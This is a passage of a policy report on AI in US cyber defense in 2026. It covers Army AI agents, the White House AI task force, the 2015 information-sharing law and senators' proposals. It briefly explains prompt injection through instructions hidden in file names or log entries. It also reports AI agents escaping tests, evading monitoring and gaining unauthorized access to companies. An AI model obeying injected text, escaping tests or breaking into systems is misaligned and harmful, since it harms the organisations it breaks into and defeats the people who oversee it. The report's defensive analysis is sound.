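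The Army's request takes this into account. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* describes adjustable confidence thresholds for different levels of response, an undo function and a "master kill switch" that would stop pending actions at the higher levels within seconds. These are good precautions, but the switch does nothing about actions already taken. A firewall block is easy to undo, but a patch that has crashed an important system may be much harder to undo, and the November outages showed how much damage patches can do even when people install them. It would therefore make sense to let the agents block suspicious traffic by themselves long before letting them patch anything without approval.

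#### When the bill arrives

AI companies usually charge by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, so the Army pays more when an agent examines more alerts or examines each one more thoroughly. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, using 5,000 tokens on each of a million daily alerts would cost $5,000 a day, or about $1.8 million a year. Using 100,000 tokens on each alert would cost $36.5 million a year. An attacker could raise the bill further by deliberately setting off alerts.

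Breaking Defense's *Army cyber defenses need ‘dedicated funding’ for AI, top official says* (2026) reports that Pugh wants dedicated funding for AI because Army Cyber Command cannot pay for it from its operating budget alone. Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, warned companies not to offer a pilot that looks great and then has "an inflated cost at the end". The obvious way to save money is to let cheap software discard routine alerts and use an expensive model only for the puzzling ones, but the cheap software could discard an important alert.

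#### When the agent is the target

An agent that can disconnect computers and change firewalls needs extensive permissions, which makes it an attractive target. Sok said that a "bunch of agents roaming around" with vulnerabilities would leave the Army more exposed. An attacker could manipulate an agent without breaking into its software. Language models process instructions and data as the same kind of text, so an intruder could hide an instruction in a file name or log entry that the agent might obey. An intruder could also make an attack appear to come from a commander's account, so that the Army's defenses lock the commander out.

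Katie Sutton (2026), the Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber policy, told Congress in April that AI models can be compromised at every point in their supply chains, from poisoned training data to manipulation after installation. This is a reason to give each AI agent as few permissions as possible and to keep the kill switch outside the agents' control. Separate agents could also check each other's decisions, but a trick that fools one may fool them all if they run on the same model.

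#### Agents already at work

Griffin was still at the proposal stage in August. Proposals were due on August 27, and up to seven companies could present their ideas. The Army has announced the project but has published no results showing that IRON can stop an intruder. A smaller effort, Army Cyber Command's Task Force Lexington, has gone further. The group of eight to ten people, set up in April, builds agents that imitate jobs such as network analyst or developer. By August, 17 teams of these agents were searching the Pentagon's network every day, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*.

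The command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said that people remained responsible for all decisions about risk. "We have not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf," he said. His command has avoided commercial frontier models, partly because of token costs. This suggests that access to the best model matters less for routine searches than the debate about Mythos implies, although Eubank did not say how many intruders the agents had found or missed. By October the task force had drawn up a plan for an entire protection team made up of agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

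### Defense and offense in the Pentagon's cyber strategy

Sutton's office spent months preparing a new cyber strategy for the whole Pentagon. Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (2026) reported in early September that the strategy was days from release. Officials had described a plan that emphasized offensive operations, AI and closer ties with industry. The Record reports that Sutton took guidance from the White House's March strategy, which already combined defensive and offensive operations.

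The combination could help defenders if Cyber Command disables an attacker's servers before the attacker reaches an American network. It also creates a conflict over what to do with the flaws AI finds. If a military team finds a serious flaw in widely used software, reporting it would protect American hospitals and banks, while keeping it secret might give the team a way into a foreign network. Officials will face that choice more often as AI finds more flaws. Keeping a flaw secret is also becoming riskier, because an adversary with a similar model can find it too.

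Attack and defense also compete for people. In September, Sutton said that military demand for cyber operations far exceeded what the force could supply, and called this a reason to use more AI (Otto, 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*). The same month, Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the defense of the Pentagon's networks, said that decades of delayed maintenance had left them in "potential peril" (*Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'*, 2026). If AI agents free some specialists from routine work, commanders who want more operations and administrators with old servers to replace will both want those specialists.

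## The White House AI task force and the proposals in Congress

By the fall of 2026, the Treasury was running Gold Eagle, the NSA was setting the threshold for model testing, and ONCD was running the pilots for utilities and hospitals. On October 4, President Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. He called it the "Super Intelligence Force" because he has tried to rebrand AI as "super intelligence", according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The rebranding probably also explains why the FBI used that term in its warnings about ARTEX. Senators call the task force the Super Intelligence Task Force.

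### Members, mandate and powers

| Member | Main job | Role on the task force |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence | Chair |
| Emil Michael | Chief technology officer of the Pentagon | Vice chair |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Member |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Member |

The task force may have other members. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on the day of the announcement that Clayton and Ferguson would head the group, but by November the vice chair was Michael.

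The task force's mandate is much broader than cyber defense. Trump wants the group to keep the United States ahead in AI while protecting Americans' interests, and to talk to consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators and AI companies. A week earlier, he hosted the heads of AI companies at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord, under which they would in effect police themselves.

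The announcement assigned the group to coordinate and consult, but did not mention a budget or the authority to give agencies orders. The group's influence comes mainly from its direct access to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Members can also use the powers of their own agencies. For example, the June order had already assigned Kupor's office to hire cybersecurity specialists.

The day after the announcement, Geller (2026) wrote in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the project. ONCD's Cairncross is not among the four named members either. Clayton has access to intelligence about attackers, and Michael deals with military technology, but none of the four runs an agency whose main job is to protect civilian networks. The task force can still ask CISA for advice, but a seat would let CISA object to an unworkable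 plan while others are still writing it. This matters because CISA would have to carry out much of any plan for utilities and hospitals.

The government's partnerships with operators had also weakened before October. The administration had ended CIPAC, a council through which the government and operators coordinated across sectors. *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) reports that Representative Bennie Thompson, the Mississippi Democrat likely to chair the House Homeland Security Committee from January, wants to make sure that CIPAC's planned replacement, Anchor-CI, gets up and running. Until it does, the task force has to reach operators without a forum like CIPAC.

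In September, Trump had so far spoken only of an AI czar and an "AI Force". That month, Frank Cilluffo and Nick Sellers of Auburn University's McCrary Institute, which studies threats to critical infrastructure, wrote in *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission* (2026) that a new organization would "accomplish little without clear objectives, authorities and accountability." The task force has a chair who can be held accountable, but its stated objectives are vague and its authority is unclear.

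### The meeting of November 12

On November 12 the task force discussed how to get more information about AI-related attacks and accidents, an administration spokesperson told Reuters (*Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, 2026). Michael said the government was making progress on national standards for how AI developers should disclose accidents and exchange information about cyber threats. The members also discussed options for encouraging operators to disclose vulnerabilities and attacks "without fear of legal consequences". The spokesperson did not specify the options, and the group announced no decision.

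Reports from developers matter because some companies have been slow to admit accidents. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI and other companies disclosed more cases in which their agents had escaped from tests. These disclosures often came weeks or months after the escapes, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. In September, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had gained unauthorized access to three real companies during testing.

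In October, two senators wrote that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" involving OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. That total is hard to interpret because it includes escapes and attempts to avoid monitoring as well as "other unexpected actions", many of which may have harmed nobody. A reporting standard would need to distinguish a model that broke into a company from one that only ignored an instruction.

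In addition to a standard, Cilluffo and Sellers want the law to require rapid reports of serious incidents to the government and the affected organizations, and to make companies preserve the evidence. Providers would also warn one another, so that an attacker who loses access to one AI service cannot simply move to another.

A legal duty to report makes sense for developers. There are only a few leading ones, they can afford to comply, and the company that caused an accident has the strongest reason to keep quiet about it. Legal protection is a better starting point for operators, because they are usually the victims and many are small. A fine for late reporting could hit a town's water department while its only technician is still trying to restart the pumps.

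Asking operators only about attacks that used AI would be a mistake, because a hospital can rarely tell whether a person or an AI agent guessed a password. If operators reported all serious attacks and attached their records, specialists could look for signs of AI afterward. The reports could also help them estimate how much damage AI causes, for which there are no good figures.

### What the 2015 information-sharing law protects

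Companies have been able to share information about attacks under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The law protects companies from lawsuits when they monitor their systems for defensive purposes or share threat information in the ways it allows. Without it, some of that monitoring might violate rules on wiretapping or surveillance. The law also exempts such sharing from antitrust rules, shields the information from public-records requests and limits how regulators may use it.

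Suppose a regional bank notices an unknown AI agent moving through customers' accounts. Its security staff want to record the agent's traffic, which may contain customers' messages, and send the agent's network addresses and methods to CISA and other banks. Under the law, they can do this within minutes if they follow its conditions. Without the law, the bank's lawyers would have to consider whether the recording was legal, whether a customer could sue over the report, and whether rival banks may exchange the information. The bank would also gain little from sharing, because the warning mostly helps others, so staying silent would be safer for it even if the agent was already operating in a dozen other banks.

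*Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) says that without the law, "the lawyers get a veto over the threat feeds." That may overstate the problem, because companies could still share some technical details that involve no customer data. But even a short delay in sharing matters against attackers as fast as those who used ARTEX.

The law's protections cover monitoring and sharing, but customers can still sue a bank over the weak security that let an attacker in. If the task force wants operators to report "without fear of legal consequences", it will need something broader than a renewal of the law. A promise not to use a company's report against it would be fairly easy to defend, but immunity for the breach itself would be much harder to justify, because fear of lawsuits is one reason companies invest in security.

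### Whether the law is in force

The law was still in force in early December 2026, but it expires on December 11 unless Congress acts. Some reports give the expiry date as September 30, which was the deadline before Congress extended it. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the extension was in a stopgap funding bill passed by the Senate and then the House. *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11* (Edwards, 2026) gives the House vote on September 1 as 370 to 48.

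Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports that the protection has already lapsed twice, once during the 2025 government shutdown. Current funding for the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, also runs out on December 11. If Congress misses the deadline, companies could lose their legal protection on the same day that CISA, which receives many of their reports, loses its funding.

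The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. He will accept a long-term renewal only if it contains a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Members of both parties, the White House and a coalition of 35 industry groups, including banks and utilities, support renewal. The industry groups want Congress to extend the protections through 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026).

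The groups hope to put the renewal into the annual defense policy bill, which Congress almost always passes. Congress could also add it to a large spending bill or pass another short extension. Michael Garcia, a former government cyber official, told Starks that Republican leaders might overrule Paul. Paul will lose his chairmanship in January because the Democrats won control of both houses in November, but he has held up cyber bills before while in the minority.

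Another extension of a few months would prevent a lapse but leave companies unsure what the rules will be in the spring. Doc McConnell of the security company Finite State called such renewals "counterproductive" and argued that the country has bet on voluntary sharing as its model of collective security (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*). He is right that the uncertainty burdens companies, since one that automates its sharing has to plan for possibly turning it off again. The renewal would also help Gold Eagle, which depends on voluntary reports, and support the task force's aim of encouraging disclosure.

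### The letter from Senators Cantwell and Rounds

On November 17, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, sent Clayton a letter that deals mostly with defending networks (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, and Rounds chairs the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity. Their October letter focused on standards and independent testing of AI models. It also asked for enough money and expertise for CAISI, which they called by a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

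The senators give four reasons for urgency: the PHP flaws that AI found, unauthorized AI agents in bank accounts, recent data breaches in Japan, and the risks of foreign models. Their evidence on foreign models is thin. Researchers at Cohere, an AI company that sells competing models, reported that a Chinese Qwen model tried to connect to a server in China without authorization during a security test. The senators concede that this does not prove malicious intent. The problem of agents in bank accounts is more immediate. Some banks cannot tell whether an agent is working for the customer or for a thief, and blocking every agent would also lock out customers who had asked an AI to pay their bills.

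#### Defensive tools and who should get them

The senators want AI tools that continuously look for vulnerabilities, develop and test fixes, and block attacks before they spread. NIST would write guidance and methods for evaluating the tools. CISA would speed up their adoption by banks, hospitals, utilities, small businesses and government agencies. Priority would also go to federal websites, the widely used software the internet depends on, and military suppliers.

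Because patches can take weeks or months to test and install, the senators also want organizations to have immediate protection in the meantime. For example, a hospital could use a firewall rule to block the kind of message that triggers a flaw, then test the patch properly before installing it. Such protection could have reduced the pressure behind some of the hurried patching in November.

CISA is the obvious agency for the job because it already works with operators in many sectors, but it is understaffed and has no named seat on the task force that would assign the work. Maggie Hassan, the New Hampshire Democrat in line to replace Paul as committee chair, wants to reverse the cuts to CISA, according to Starks. Thompson wants to speed up hiring and extend a cybersecurity grant program for state and local governments. Those plans would make the senators' request more realistic, but they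 depend on what the new Congress passes.

#### Rules for the defenders' own agents

An agent that can repair software can also damage it. The senators want NIST to lead in developing security standards for defensive agents and the environments they run in. The standards would cover safe test environments, limits on permissions, constant monitoring, and the models and software an agent depends on. Independent tests and audits would check whether an organization's controls work.

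Most of this is practical now. An auditor can check which systems an agent can change and whether anyone reviews its actions. The senators also want agents' behavior to be explainable, which is much harder because a model's explanation of its actions may be wrong. Starting with permissions and records would make sense, since auditors can verify them without understanding how the model works.

#### A competition to protect systems faster

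The letter's most specific proposal is a "national cyber defense grand challenge". It builds on Operation Patchlight, a proposal from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress. Government, industry, researchers and the National Laboratories would use AI to find and fix flaws in important software. They would have to show that AI can shorten the time from the discovery of a critical vulnerability to effective protection on participating federal systems, critical infrastructure and defense supply chains. NIST would independently measure the results, including how reliable the fixes are.

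This is a much better target than the number of flaws found. Suppose a maintainer needs 20 days to write a patch and a hospital needs another 40 to install it, leaving the hospital exposed for 60 days. An AI that writes the patch in two days cuts the exposure to 42 days. A temporary block that works from the third day cuts it to three, although the hospital still needs the patch. A contest that measured only how fast AI writes patches would miss the larger gain from the block.

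The result would depend on who participates. A large bank might protect itself in hours while a rural utility takes months, and an average could hide the difference. NIST could instead measure how long it takes for nine out of ten participants to be safe, and count a patch that breaks a service as a failure.

The senators also asked the task force for a plan that assigns responsibilities to agencies, sets measurable milestones and specifies the money and legal powers needed. They did not propose a sum. The task force could start coordinating without a new law, but only Congress can provide new funding. The AI Cyber Defense Act would fund some of the tools. S.5061 concerns model testing and would not fund a competition.

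Greig and Smalley reported that Clayton had not commented on the letter by November 18, although he had spoken publicly about the need to use AI to find and patch vulnerabilities.

### The White House release of November 26

The White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) appeared on the evening of November 25 in Washington (November 26 UTC), eight days after the letter. The opening describes a "coordinated, whole-of-government effort" that the administration is already pursuing, and first covers the modernization of federal systems.

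The release and the senators' letter share some goals. The senators had complained that the country lacked a coordinated strategy, and they too wanted better protection for critical infrastructure and federal websites. But these goals were already in the administration's March strategy, so the overlap is weak evidence that the release was a reply to the senators.

They had asked for AI tools that reach small operators with CISA's help, NIST standards for agents, a national competition, and a plan with responsibilities and milestones. In the title and opening of the release, the government makes a general commitment to coordination but does not commit to any of these requests, so it would be premature to count any of them as met.

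Hiring at CISA would at least make one of the requests easier to carry out. In *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts*, a Townhall article from the same day, Arcand (2026) presented new hires and initiatives as signs that the White House was stepping up its cybersecurity work. More staff could help CISA bring defensive tools to operators, but the agency would still need an adoption program, and it first has to replace the people it lost.

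### Other provisions in the defense bill

The defense bill that may carry the renewal of the 2015 information-sharing law contains other cyber measures. Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology told Starks that the Senate version has a "very broad" authorization for offensive cyber operations that contractors would run with their own equipment. The authorization could give the administration part of the legal basis for its March plan to involve companies in disrupting adversaries' networks. It would also increase the need to settle who is responsible if a contractor damages an innocent company's server.

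Another provision would require an AI bill of materials, a list of a product's components, for every AI product sold to the Defense Department. If researchers found a flaw in a model, the Pentagon could look up which of its products contain that model. This would avoid the kind of long search for affected products that followed the discovery of the Log4j flaw in 2021, though the list would not show whether a model is safe.

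### Whether to name AI a critical infrastructure sector

AI is not one of the country's 16 critical infrastructure sectors. On August 20, the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed adding it and making CISA the lead agency for cyber threats to the new sector, according to *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026). The proposal covers companies, frontier models and their weights, data centers, specialized chips, and the platforms that deliver AI to users.

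Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov argue that public and private services already depend on a handful of models, so one attack could cause failures in several sectors at once. If many hospitals and banks used the same model to sort security alarms, for example, an attacker who disabled it could weaken all their defenses. Physical attacks are also a danger, since Iranian drones have attacked Amazon data centers.

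A designation would give AI companies access to federal help, often for free, including incident response, security software and current threat intelligence. The intelligence is probably the most valuable part, because a company can buy its own software but can't easily learn that a foreign service is planning to steal its model. Maksimov favors CISA because its legal mission includes coordination across sectors and it already manages eight of the existing sectors.

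Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, expects that frontier models will one day count as critical infrastructure, but he is less sure that they need their own sector, because the government could cover them under an existing one such as information technology. The space and cloud computing industries have made similar requests, and the designation would be of little use for setting priorities if it covered everything important. He also predicts that agencies would fight over who leads. The Commerce Department and the Treasury have gained prominent roles in AI policy, and both would probably resist giving CISA the lead.

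Another objection is that leading AI companies can afford to pay for their own security. They are among the richest organizations in the country, while many water utilities cannot afford a security specialist. If CISA, with its reduced staff, offered both the same free services, the companies might get help that a small utility needs more. The proposal's broad definition adds to this problem because it covers chip suppliers and data centers as well as the few developers whose models would be most dangerous in the wrong hands.

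There is a stronger case for protecting frontier models and the data centers that run them than for giving them a separate sector. The government could share intelligence with the leading developers and include them in emergency planning under the existing information technology sector, while reserving its free services for operators that cannot pay. A new sector would be easier to justify if that arrangement left nobody clearly responsible when a major AI service failed.
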